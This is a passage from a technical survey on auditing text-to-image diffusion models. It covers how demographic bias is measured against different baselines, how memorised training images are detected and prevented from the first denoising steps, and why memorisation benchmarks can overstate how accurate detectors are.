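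Ethnicity is harder still to label, because the categories overlap in appearance and differ between countries. On FairFace photographs, LLaVA recognised 99% of East Asian people but only 24% of Latino, 22% of Middle Eastern and 8% of Southeast Asian people. If a tenth of a model's portraits looked Southeast Asian, LLaVA would correctly label fewer than 1% of all the portraits as Southeast Asian. Correcting a count of seven groups requires knowing how often the classifier mistakes each group for every other, and small errors in those rates can produce impossible results.

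Some tests have had better results. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared CLIP, DeepFace and a FairFace classifier on 1,832 generated faces and found agreement of 0.94 on both race and gender, where 1 is perfect. But the images came from prompts such as "a group of three Black women", which probably produce faces typical of each category, while neutral prompts may produce more ambiguous ones.

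Model ratings can agree well with human ratings on average but still be far off on unusual pictures, which matter most in a study of stereotypes. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), people and two vision-language models rated how stereotyped images were. The human and model ratings correlated at 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age combined. But people gave one picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies an average of 0.42, while both models gave it 4.00.

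### Choosing a reference mix

Suppose 75% of a model's images of nurses show women, while women make up 87% of nurses in the workforce and 80% of those in the training images. The model over-represents women by 25 percentage points compared with an even split, but under-represents them by 12 points compared with the workforce and by 5 points compared with its training data. All three results are correct, but they measure bias against different baselines.

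Lyu and colleagues and *Newer Is Not Fairer* use parity as the baseline, which suits an operator who wants neither gender to be the default. To test whether models exaggerate existing differences, which parity doesn't show, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared the gender split in images of each occupation with that in the US workforce. In occupations where most workers are women, FLUX models more often increased the majority than reduced it, while Stable Diffusion models did the opposite. Workforce figures differ between countries and change over time, so the result depends on which country and year the auditor picks.

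For faces with no stated occupation, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used the world population as the baseline. This differs little from an even split for gender, because the population is close to parity, but it differs a lot for age. An even split across age groups would be an odd target for most purposes, so an age audit needs a population figure or some other justified mix. In six of the eight models tested, more than 80% of the faces appeared to be between 20 and 39.

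### Whether models amplify their training data

"Amplification" properly means that a model's images are more skewed than the data it learned from. Roos and colleagues point out that a comparison with real-world statistics can't show amplification, since the model may only be reproducing a skew in its data. The distinction affects the remedy. A developer can address a skew in the data by changing the data, but any skew the model adds may come from training or sampling.

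In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar compared the gender mix in Stable Diffusion's images with the mix in its training data. Most of the model's apparent amplification of gender stereotypes came from comparing different kinds of text. The training captions are detailed, while audit prompts are short and don't mention gender. Some amplification remained after they allowed for this difference.

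Suppose, for example, that the training data contain 1,000 pictures of engineers, of whom 300 are women. The captions mention gender for 200 of the women, as in "female engineer", but for only 50 of the men. Among the pictures whose captions don't mention gender, 100 of 750 engineers are women, or 13%. A model that learned this data perfectly would draw 13% women for "a photo of an engineer". It would seem to amplify the skew if the baseline were the 30% in the whole set, even though it matches the pictures whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender.

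The dispute isn't fully settled, partly because the training set is huge and has no gender labels. Seshadri and colleagues found relevant pictures by searching captions for keywords, which can miss pictures whose captions lack them. Friedrich and colleagues instead chose pictures that resembled the prompt, and reported some amplification. Seshadri and colleagues also used the 90% cut-off for CLIP that worked badly in the later test of classifiers.

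Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained diffusion models on labelled photographs of celebrities and of clothes, without captions, prompts or guidance. They applied the same classifier to the photographs and the generated images. For attributes with a fairly clear boundary, including "male", the average difference between the two sets was as low as 0.71 percentage points on the celebrity faces. For attributes on a spectrum, such as "young", it was at least 3.25 points. Many faces lie close to the boundary between young and not young, so a slight change in the images moves many of them across it. A reported age bias may therefore depend on where the classifier sets that boundary.

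That experiment suggests that denoising alone adds little gender skew, at least for models trained on these photographs. The experiment leaves out guidance, which can make the gender mix in generated images very different from that in the training data.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) has since filled part of the gap in the data by adding perceived gender and ethnicity labels to a collection of 400 million web images. How often each gender appeared with a concept in this collection predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that the models inherit much of their bias from the data, but it doesn't rule out amplification, because a model that doubled every skew in its data would be just as predictable.

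### How prompts change the result

The wording of a prompt can affect the measured gender balance far more than the classifier's errors do. In Teo and colleagues' hand-labelled images, "one person" gave 22.6% women and "a person" gave 54.8%. Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem, because opposite biases can cancel out. If half the prompts always produce men and the other half always produce women, the average is still 50% women.

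Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, which first appeared in December 2025, automated the search for prompts that produce a skew. A language model writes a gender-neutral prompt a piece at a time. At each stage, the image model runs the candidate prompts with several seeds, and a probe on its activations estimates the probability of the target gender. The search keeps the prompts $s$ with the highest values of

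$$J(s)=\log P(s)+\lambda\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(\text{man}\mid s,\text{seed}_i)\right)$$

where $P(s)$ measures how natural the prompt is to the language model, $K$ is the number of seeds, and $\lambda$ sets how much the skew counts. A separate classifier labels the final test images. The researchers tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on two versions with bias corrections, one fine-tuned and one using DiffLens. The table gives the average share of men.

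| Source of prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked occupations | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model alone | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Automated search for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

An audit with the hand-picked prompts would find the original model almost balanced. Plitsis and colleagues explain that these prompts cover occupations stereotyped in both directions, so their biases cancel out. The fine-tuned model really is balanced on prompts like these, which resemble those used to correct it, but not on the other prompts.

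The search isn't always necessary. On the fine-tuned model, telling the language model to favour men worked about as well, given the 5-point margin of error on both figures. The search made a clear difference with DiffLens and when the target was women in the original model. In the original model, it reached 66% women, compared with 46% for the instructed language model.

Small additions to a prompt had large effects. "Artist" produced 58% men, which rose to 79% when "focusing intently" was added, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women. However, some of the prompts may not be neutral. The researchers used a language model to remove prompts that revealed the target gender, including 22% of those found for men in the fine-tuned model, but one published example still contains "her". Details such as glasses or a serious expression might influence the classifier as well as the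 image, so people should check the labels for the most skewed prompts.

The search looks for the worst cases, so 91% isn't an estimate of what ordinary users see. An auditor would need a sample of real prompts to estimate that. To support a claim that a model has been corrected, an auditor would need to run both kinds of test on prompts that the developers didn't use for the correction, and count the results separately for each prompt.

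## Signs of a memorised image in the first denoising steps

A memorised prompt gives nearly the same picture on every seed, while most prompts give a different one each time. An auditor can look for this repetition by generating several pictures from one prompt and comparing them, but that takes several full runs. An operator can also measure the tendency towards a single image in the intermediate steps, often as early as the first, and stop the run before it produces the copy.

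### How hard the prompt pushes

With ordinary prompts, pictures from the same seed often share a layout and colours even when the prompts differ, so the starting noise must have a lot of influence. With a memorised prompt it has almost none. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, reasoned that such a prompt must push the run unusually hard. They measure the push by the length of the text-conditional noise prediction, averaged over $T$ denoising steps:

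$$d=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\big\|_2$$

Here $e_p$ is the encoded prompt and $e_\emptyset$ is the encoded empty prompt. If the auditor uses several seeds, they average over those too. They then flag the prompt if $d$ exceeds a threshold. Guided sampling already computes both predictions, so measuring $d$ adds almost no computation.

The detector was tested on 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1 copy training images, and on 2,000 prompts assumed not to be memorised. The 2,000 were image captions, prompts from a gallery of user prompts, and random strings.

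| Steps used, out of 50 | Seeds | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.960 | 76.0% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.990 | 91.2% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.996 | 95.4% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.989 | 94.4% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.998 | 98.2% | 7.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.989 | 93.4% | 9.6 |

Comparing finished pictures from 32 seeds took 79 seconds and caught only 53.0%. That time looks too short compared with the time for four seeds, and I would not rely on it. Going from one step to ten improved detection a lot, but the other 40 steps added nothing, so the useful signal comes early.

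The distribution of scores for the memorised prompts has two peaks. Prompts that make the model reproduce a whole training image tend to score higher than "template" prompts, which make it reproduce part of an image and vary the rest.

The same quantity can show which words are responsible. For each word (strictly, each token), Wen and colleagues calculate how strongly $d$ would respond to a small change in that word's encoding:

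$$S_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big\|\nabla_{e_i}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\big\|_2\Big\|_2$$

In their examples, changing the two highest-scoring words largely removed the copy, but extensive changes to the other words did not, even when those changes removed an artist's name. Some of the trigger words were symbols or filler that nobody would suspect, so a list of forbidden names would miss them.

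### The same first step on every seed

At the first step the network's input is pure noise, so a good noise prediction is almost identical to the input. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) examine the small difference between the two, $\delta=\epsilon_\theta(x_T,T,y)-x_T$, where $y$ is the prompt. For memorised prompts, this difference looks much the same on every seed.

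Hintersdorf and colleagues run the first step on ten seeds, normalise the remainders and compare every pair with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The highest of the 45 values is the prompt's score. They set the threshold at 0.428, one standard deviation above the average score for 50,000 ordinary captions, and use it to decide when switching off parts of the network has removed a memorised image. An auditor screening prompts would need a higher threshold, because about 16% of ordinary prompts would exceed this one if their scores followed a bell curve.

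This method doesn't need a prediction without the prompt, but it needs at least two seeds, whereas one seed is enough to measure the size of the push.

### Why the training image appears so soon

Kim and colleagues, whose *How Diffusion Models Memorize* supplied the first-step result mentioned at the start, explain both signals. They assume that the network's predictions are ideal averages over the possible images and that clean predictions stay below some fixed size. Let $x^*$ be a training latent, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be the expected squared error of the noise prediction for $x^*$ with its own caption, at the noise level of the first step. Then for any tolerance $r$,

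$$\Pr\big(\|\hat x_{T,c}-x^*\|\le r\big)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\bar\alpha_T}{\bar\alpha_T}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_T}{r^2}$$

where $\hat x_{T,c}$ is the clean prediction made with the caption. The proof is short. The error in the clean prediction is the error in the noise prediction multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_T)/\bar\alpha_T}$, and Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity with a small average can be large.

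The required error is very small. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, $\bar\alpha_T$ is about 0.0047, so the fraction in front is about 213. If the values in a latent have a variance of about 1, and we want a typical error of at most 0.3 per value with 90% probability, the squared noise error has to be below about 0.00004 per value. A model that always guessed the average image would already achieve about 0.005, because the input is nearly all noise. "Low training loss" therefore means roughly a hundred times lower than that baseline.

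Also, the inequality applies to a noised copy of the training image, whereas generation starts from pure noise. Kim and colleagues' argument covers pure noise only in the limit where $\bar\alpha_T$ goes to zero. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, $\bar\alpha_T$ stays above zero, and the image keeps about 7% of its strength. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, predictions from pure noise were less accurate than predictions from noised training images.

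Without the prompt, nothing identifies $x^*$, and the clean prediction should be near the average $\mu$ of the training latents. Guidance then combines the two predictions into

$$\hat x_{T,g}\approx\mu+g\,(x^*-\mu)$$

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler aims for a point 7.5 times as far from the average as the training image is. The formal bound on the unprompted prediction is not useful at realistic sizes, since for a Stable Diffusion latent it contains $e$ raised to a power above 2,000. Measurements support this step of the argument instead, as the unprompted predictions were closest to the estimated average in the first denoising steps and moved away from it later.

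The overshoot affects the rest of the run through the latent. Write $\Delta_t$ for the prompted clean prediction minus the unprompted one. Compared with an unguided step from the same latent, a guided step moves the next latent by an extra $g\,\eta_t\Delta_t$, where $\eta_t$ depends only on the schedule. Both branches of the network receive that latent. The unprompted branch therefore begins to move towards the training image too, although it never receives the prompt. At the last step,

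$$x_0-x^*=(\hat x_{1,c}-x^*)+(g-1)\,\Delta_1$$

so at a guidance scale of 7.5, any disagreement left between the branches counts 6.5 times. If both have reached the training image, the result is a copy.

One detector measures the length of the text-conditional noise prediction, which is $\|\Delta_t\|$ times a factor set by the noise level. For a memorised prompt at the first step, this length reflects the distance between the training image and the average image, so a memorised image close to the average would score low. The other detector, from Hintersdorf and colleagues, compares the remainder, which is about $0.002\,x_T-0.07\,\hat x_{T,c}$ on Stable Diffusion's schedule and so is mostly the clean prediction with its sign reversed. For a memorised prompt, the clean prediction is the same picture every time, whereas an ordinary prompt leaves many pictures possible and the starting noise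 shifts the prediction towards different ones.

Kim and colleagues tested this account in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 446 pairs of captions and training images, with 20 seeds per pair. For 135 captions, at least one seed produced a close copy of the training image. For these captions, the first prompted predictions were closer to the training image, the guided predictions were closer to the predicted overshoot, and the gap between the branches stayed larger for most of the run.

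Kim and colleagues warn that agreement between the two branches does not necessarily mean a copy is forming. Suppose the training image has a probability of 0.5 given the caption alone and one in a million given the empty prompt, so the gap between these probabilities starts at about 0.5. If evidence from the latent multiplies the odds of the training image by 1,000, the gap grows to 0.998. If it multiplies them by a billion, the gap shrinks to 0.001 because both probabilities are close to 1. But the gap is also close to zero when the latent is strong evidence for other images, since both probabilities are then close to 0. In the experiments, ordinary prompts had smaller gaps than memorised ones, even though their predictions were further from the training image. An auditor who finds a small gap still has to check which image the branches are predicting.

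### Narrow peaks in the probability landscape

A memorised image can also be described as a narrow peak in the model's probability distribution, where even slightly different images are much less likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2024) measures this narrowness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability. A large negative eigenvalue means that the peak falls steeply in the corresponding direction. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, memorised prompts already had a different pattern of eigenvalues from other prompts at the first denoising step.

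A full set of eigenvalues for a latent with 16,384 values is too expensive to compute for every prompt. Jeon and colleagues show that the detector from Wen and colleagues approximates what they want. Take two bell-shaped distributions, with and without the prompt, that share a centre and principal directions, and let $\kappa_{i,c}$ and $\kappa_i$ be their sharpness in direction $i$. The expected squared difference between their scores (the gradients of log-probability) is

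$$\sum_i\frac{(\kappa_i-\kappa_{i,c})^2}{\kappa_{i,c}}$$

The length of the text-conditional noise prediction therefore measures how much the prompt sharpens the peak. Their own detector multiplies the difference between the scores by the difference between the Hessians, so the change in sharpness in each direction is raised to the fourth power instead of squared. If the prompt sharpens one direction by 10% and another by 50%, the second counts about 18 times as much under the original measure and about 460 times as much under the new one. This helps at the first step, when the differences are still small.

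With four seeds and one step, the new detector caught 98.2% of the memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 94.4% for the original. In later timings it took 13 to 21 times as long, though Jeon and colleagues call the extra computation minimal. The original detector caught 97.8% when run for five steps, which generating the image requires anyway. I see little reason to compute the Hessian unless the decision has to come after one step.

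The later timings come from Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*. Anisotropy here means that the sharpness differs between directions, as it does at low noise. They argue that length is then a poor guide, because a steep direction can be offset by a flat one, and that the angle is more informative. Near a memorised image, the prompted and unprompted branches both point towards it, so the prompt's push should line up with the direction the unprompted branch already favours. With $s$ for the unprompted score and $s^\Delta$ for the prompted score minus the unprompted one, their detector is

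$$M=\gamma_1\cos\big(s^\Delta(x_T,t\approx0),\,s(x_T,t\approx0)\big)+\gamma_2\,\big\|s^\Delta(x_T,t\approx T)\big\|$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are weights. It involves no denoising. Both terms use the same pure noise, but for the cosine the network receives a label saying that its input is almost clean.

The theorem behind the cosine concerns a latent close to a memorised image. It doesn't cover pure noise labelled as almost clean, an input that would not have appeared in training, so the case for the detector is empirical. With one seed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it caught 93.5%, compared with 89.6% for the original detector and 90.8% for the Hessian version, and it took about a fifth as long as the Hessian version. With one seed on Stable Diffusion 2.0, it again caught more than either, though the Hessian version had a slightly higher AUC.

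### Steps of an abnormal size

Memorised images from Stable Diffusion 1 sometimes look damaged, with broken textures or harsh edges. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced this damage to the model's default sampler, PNDM, which reuses earlier predictions to choose each step, so an overshoot at one step affects later ones. With the DDIM sampler, the finished image can look normal, but the latents still move by abnormal amounts during denoising.

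Their detector compares the size of each move, $\|\delta_t\|=\|x_t-x_{t+1}\|$, with its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at the same step in 50 ordinary generations:

$$s_t=\left|\frac{\|\delta_t\|-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right|$$

The score is the largest $s_t$ up to the current step. In practice, it performs about as well as the detector from Wen and colleagues. With one seed and the first three steps, it caught 92.2% of memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their detector caught 91.6% in the same test. With eight seeds and all the steps, the figures were 99.2% and 98.8%.

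*Broken Memories* explains the abnormal moves by assuming that the noise prediction is far larger with a memorised prompt than without it. That seems unlikely, because both predictions estimate noise of the same size. The account by Kim and colleagues, in which guidance multiplies a modest difference between the two predictions, explains the moves better.

The size of each move is useful to an outside auditor because it can be computed from the saved latents of a guided run. Those latents are not enough to compute the text-conditional noise prediction, because they do not reveal the prompted and unprompted predictions separately.

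### Attention, and finding the copied region

Other detectors use cross-attention, the mechanism through which the prompt influences the network's output. Ren and colleagues observed that attention concentrates on particular tokens when a prompt is memorised. Detectors based on this pattern have worked less well in other researchers' tests. In Jeon and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a version using the first step caught 11.6% of memorised prompts, and a version using the last of 50 steps caught none. Huang and colleagues got 62.2% using attention over the whole run, so the result seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

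Bright Ending detects memorised images at the last denoising step, when the token that marks the end of the prompt places unusually strong attention on copied parts of the picture. Using this attention map to weight the text-conditional noise prediction caught 95.0% on one seed, against 94.8% without the map. The map barely improves detection and is available only once the picture is finished, but it does indicate which part is a copy.

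*JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) locates copied regions more accurately by testing how much the clean prediction changes when the noisy input changes. Brightening the input slightly should brighten the prediction by a similar amount if the model is composing a new wall or sky, but should hardly change it if the model is reproducing a stored image.

An earlier method by Gwangho Kim and Sungyoon Lee measures how much each point in the prediction depends on the same point in the input. This is ambiguous. To reconstruct a clear sky, the network averages over many points, say $N$ of them, so each depends on itself with a weight of only $1/N$, which is almost as low as in a copied region. They correct for this by subtracting a second map, made without the prompt or with an earlier version of the model. Mahajan and colleagues add up the weights on all the points instead. For the sky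 they sum to $N\times1/N=1$, and for a copied region they sum to nearly 0, so no second map is needed. With $J$ for the table of weights, $C$ for the number of channels in the latent and $i$ for a position, the score is

$$s_t(i)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big(1-\sum_j J_{(c,i),(c,j)}\Big)$$

Computing a map for a Stable Diffusion latent, which has four channels, takes eight network evaluations and no gradients. At step 15 of 50 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the median sum was 0.88 in ordinary images and 0.41 inside copied regions.

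The noise level matters a great deal. Mahajan and colleagues work out a simple case, a region of $N$ points that all share one brightness, where $\tau$ is the model's uncertainty about that brightness. If $\nu$ is the strength of the noise divided by that of the signal, the weights sum to

$$\frac{1}{1+\nu^2/(N\tau^2)}$$

For a region of 100 points, with $\tau=1$ if the content is new and $\tau=0.1$ if it is memorised, the formula gives:

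| Noise relative to signal | Stage in Stable Diffusion | New content | Memorised content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6 | Start | 0.32 | 0.005 |
| 3 | About step 15 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | Last step | 1.00 | 0.998 |

Memorised and non-memorised regions are easiest to tell apart in the middle denoising steps. In the first steps, the noise hides so much that the prediction barely depends on its input in almost any region. By the last steps, the input is so clear that the prediction depends on it even in memorised regions.

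Mahajan and colleagues score each map by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover. For partly copied images, the maps at step 15 scored 0.969 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.980 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 0.913 and 0.948 for the best earlier maps. The maps also mark plain backgrounds in ordinary pictures, so the full method, JaRS+, first checks whether the picture contains a copy by testing whether the 90th percentile of the map is high at an earlier step.

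### Early with a prompt, later without one

Mahajan and colleagues tested three text-to-image models and found that memorisation was easiest to detect at step 5 of 50 in all three. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the AUC on the images used for tuning was 0.955 at the first step, 0.988 at step 5 and 0.809 at step 45. When an image is memorised, the prompt determines its content almost at once, while an ordinary run still depends on its starting noise.

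The early signal is of little use for locating the copied region. At the first step, the median score was 2.66 inside that region and 2.19 outside it, so the whole picture looked suspicious. By step 15, the score outside had fallen to 0.41, about the level of an ordinary picture, while the score inside was still 2.33.

They also trained a model of faces that takes no prompt. They pasted a watermark into 10% of its 70,000 training photographs and included 20 other photographs 100 times each. For this model, the alarm worked best at step 30. Without a prompt to commit a run to the watermark from the start, whether and where it appears is settled as the image takes shape.

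I think the lack of a prompt is only part of the reason. Near-copies of whole photographs stood out much sooner in the same model, with an AUC of 0.960 at step 5 and 1.000 from step 15. The watermark covers 3.8% of a picture on average, and the 90th percentile ignores the highest tenth of the map, so it can miss a region that small completely. Within watermarked pictures, the map already separated the watermark from the face well at step 15, with an AUC of 0.949. When Mahajan and colleagues tuned the percentile as well as the steps, the overlap score for watermarked faces rose from 0.638 to 0.819. An auditor looking for small logos should use a higher percentile and check several steps.

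### How the detectors compare

The table gives results for four seeds per prompt. "Caught" is the share of memorised prompts caught at 1% false alarms.

| Detector | Step | SD 1.4: AUC | SD 1.4: caught | SD 2: AUC | SD 2: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 1 | 0.992 | 94.4% | 0.980 | 87.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | 5 | 0.997 | 97.8% | 0.984 | 91.7% |
| Wen and colleagues | 50 | 0.996 | 98.2% | 0.990 | 94.9% |
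| Jeon and colleagues | 1 | 0.998 | 98.2% | 0.991 | 89.5% |
| Asthana and Belagiannis | None | 0.999 | 98.4% | 0.981 | 89.0% |
| Bright Ending | 50 | 0.997 | 98.0% | 0.990 | 94.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | All | 0.998 | 98.0% | – | – |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 5 | 0.946 | 87.3% | 0.992 | 97.1% |

The first six rows use the same memorised prompts. The last two come from separate tests, and the last row uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 while the others use 2.0. In the last row's test, comparing the prompted and unprompted scores at the final step caught 94.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the lower figure for JaRS+ partly reflects a harder test.

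For Stable Diffusion 1.4, most differences between detectors are too small to matter. With 500 memorised prompts, detection rates of 98.4% and 98.2% differ by one prompt. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, running more denoising steps still helps, and no method that uses only the first step reached 90%. The simplest detector, run for at least five steps, remains a good default. The newer detectors are worth their added complexity when an auditor has only latents, has no unprompted prediction, or needs to know which part of an image is copied.

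### Preventing the copy

An operator can use the same signals to steer a run away from the training image. Wen and colleagues adjust the encoded prompt until the text-conditional noise prediction at the first step is small, and then generate as usual. Asthana and Belagiannis do the same with their own score. Jeon and colleagues adjust the starting noise instead of the prompt, searching for a place where the landscape is less sharp, which a new random seed would rarely find. Huang and colleagues timed this search at 50.5 seconds an image, compared with 2.5 seconds for adjusting the prompt and 1.7 seconds for adjusting neither.

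Jain and colleagues take another approach, leaving guidance off at first and turning it on later. Kim and colleagues explain that this can work because the early steps then lack the extra term $g\,\eta_t\Delta_t$, so the prompt doesn't pull the latent towards the training image.

When the latents move abnormally, *Broken Memories* rescales them during the run to the range seen in ordinary runs, with stricter limits for strong cases. This adds about 0.01 seconds per image, and no output counted as a copy in the test on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

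Hintersdorf and colleagues look for neurons in the cross-attention layers that respond abnormally to a memorised prompt, then switch off the smallest set that brings the similarity between seeds below their threshold. For exact copies, the median was four neurons, and for 28 prompts one neuron was enough. Similarity to the training image fell from 0.83 to 0.09, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. Two neurons in one layer, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the exact-copy prompts. A developer can make this change before releasing the weights, and users can't turn it off as easily as a filter.

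Most of these methods alter the whole picture, including parts that were never copied. Mahajan and colleagues applied the adjusted prompt only inside the region marked by their map. This left copies in 9.0% of cases, compared with 20.5% when they applied the prompt to the whole picture, and changed the rest of the picture far less.

That 20.5% is a reason not to treat a small detector score after the adjustment as good evidence that the model has stopped copying, since the adjustment works by making that score small. To check a correction, an operator has to compare the finished pictures with the training image, or at least with each other.

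### Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and models with few steps

The main experiments on these detectors use Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, their fine-tuned relative Realistic Vision, and small models trained for the purpose. The scores can't be carried over to Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. The closest evidence comes from Mahajan and colleagues' face model, which is a rectified-flow model like those two. Sensitivity maps worked on it, but it is small and takes no prompt.

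The theory carries over more easily. In a rectified-flow model the clean prediction is $x_t-t\,v$, so its error is exactly $t$ times the error in the predicted direction $v$. At the first step $t=1$, and the argument of Kim and colleagues becomes

$$\Pr\big(\|\hat x_{1,c}-x^*\|\le r\big)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\varepsilon_v}{r^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_v$ is the expected squared error in $v$ for the training image and its caption. The factor of 213 disappears. So does the mismatch between noised images and pure noise, because at $t=1$ they are the same thing. If these models memorise a caption and its image, the first step should therefore reveal it at least as clearly.

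It may be harder to measure. FLUX.1-dev doesn't make an unprompted prediction by default, so detectors that subtract one can't be used. An auditor could still compare first clean predictions across seeds, record the size of each move, or compute a sensitivity map. The map is only useful after the first step, because at $t=1$ the score is the same at every point, whatever the model has memorised.

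Stopping early saves less in models that use few steps. Ending a 50-step run after one step saves 98% of the work, while ending a four-step run at the same point saves 75%. A four-step run may also skip the noise levels at which copied regions stand out. Mahajan and colleagues leave single-step generators to future work. Building on their face model, researchers could plant known duplicates in the training data, distil the model into one that needs fewer steps, and check which detectors still find the copies.

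## Checking whether a memorisation detector is right

On the standard test prompts, the best memorisation detectors score close to perfect. Those scores depend on which prompts researchers have labelled as memorised, and many of the labels are doubtful. Even if a detector's score is accurate, most of its alarms could be false in everyday use, because memorised prompts are probably rare.

### What counts as a copy

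Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, use a deliberately strict test. They count a generated image $\hat x$ as a copy of a training image $x$ only if the distance $\ell(x,\hat x)$ is at most a small threshold $\delta$. The prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" produced a clearly recognisable portrait, but the four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away, so it didn't count as a copy. Someone could still object to a model drawing their face even if the image isn't a copy by this test.

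Most later studies use SSCD, a copy-detection network that turns each picture into a list of numbers and compares two lists by cosine similarity. Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, call a generated image $x$ memorised if it scores above a threshold $\tau$ against any image in the training set $D$:

$$\max_{x'\in D}\ \mathrm{SSCD}(x,x')>\tau$$

Researchers often compare a generated image only with the training image that came with the prompt, and they disagree about the threshold for calling it a copy. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) uses 0.5 and *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.7, so an image that scores 0.6 counts as a copy only in the first study.

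An exact copy reproduces the whole training image. In a copied template, part of the picture stays the same for every seed and the rest varies, as when a phone case's shape and background stay the same but its pattern changes. A copied region can be any part of an otherwise new picture, such as a watermark that appears in a different place each time.

A score for the whole image easily misses copied templates and regions. Suppose a model copies 40% of a picture exactly and fills the rest with unrelated content. The average squared difference falls by about 40%, so the distance is still $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 77%, of the distance between two unrelated pictures. For the watermark that Mahajan and colleagues planted, which covers 3.8% of a picture, the distance is 98% of that between unrelated pictures.

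SSCD compares learned features rather than pixels, but it has the same weakness. In one experiment, Kowalczuk and colleagues saw template copying increase, but SSCD scores didn't properly reflect it. Webster (2023) notes in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* that labelling a template copy correctly requires finding the original and masking the parts that vary. A fixed mask doesn't help when a watermark's position varies between images, so Mahajan and colleagues searched each image for the place that best matched the known watermark.

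### Where the known copies come from

According to Hong and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues first looked for the most repeated images among 160 million in the training data. They then generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, or 175 million pictures from 350,000 captions. They kept the captions whose pictures were very similar to each other and checked those pictures against the training images.

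Webster's search took far less computation. It grouped two billion image encodings to find candidates, then used a few evaluations of the network to predict which of 20 million prompts would produce a copy. The resulting list for Stable Diffusion 1 has 500 prompts, and nearly every detector in the previous section was tested on it. Webster sorted the confirmed copies into template copies and two kinds of exact copy. In a matching copy, the prompt reproduces the image it captioned, and in a retrieved copy, it reproduces an image that had a different caption.

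According to Kim and No, Webster assigned only 345 of the 500 prompts to a group, and just 86 of those are matching copies.

Both searches are more likely to find images that occur many times in the training data, so they reveal little about images memorised for other reasons. Webster's filter may also make detectors that use the first steps look more accurate than they are. The filter is based on a few network evaluations, so it may well reject a memorised prompt that shows no early sign of memorisation, leaving that prompt off the list.

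The problem is more serious with MemBench, which has 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,500 for Stable Diffusion 2. Hong and colleagues searched for these prompts without using any training data. A language model suggests words for one gap in a sentence at a time, and the search picks each word with probability proportional to $e^{D/K}$, where $D$ is the first-step score from Wen and colleagues' detector and $K$ is a constant. They then looked for matching pictures on the web and checked the matches by eye. This confirms that the copies are real, but the search hardly ever visits a memorised prompt with a low $D$. Testing that detector on MemBench would therefore be circular.

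MemBench was built to test corrections, and it suits that purpose better than checking detectors. Even for testing corrections, its 3,000 prompts are not all independent cases, because the search that finds them also makes variations on prompts it has already found.

### Why a high AUC can mislead

Mahajan and colleagues used existing labels, based on four seeds per prompt, to check whether 400 of Webster's prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce copies. For 181 of them, none of the four pictures was a verified copy. The table gives the AUC for each group against the same 400 ordinary prompts, for their detector and for a comparison of the prompted and unprompted scores at the last step.

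| Prompts | Number | JaRS+ | Prompted and unprompted scores compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template copies | 147 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Matching copies | 44 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retrieved copies | 28 | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| No verified copy | 181 | 0.893 | 0.931 |
| All | 400 | 0.946 | 0.969 |

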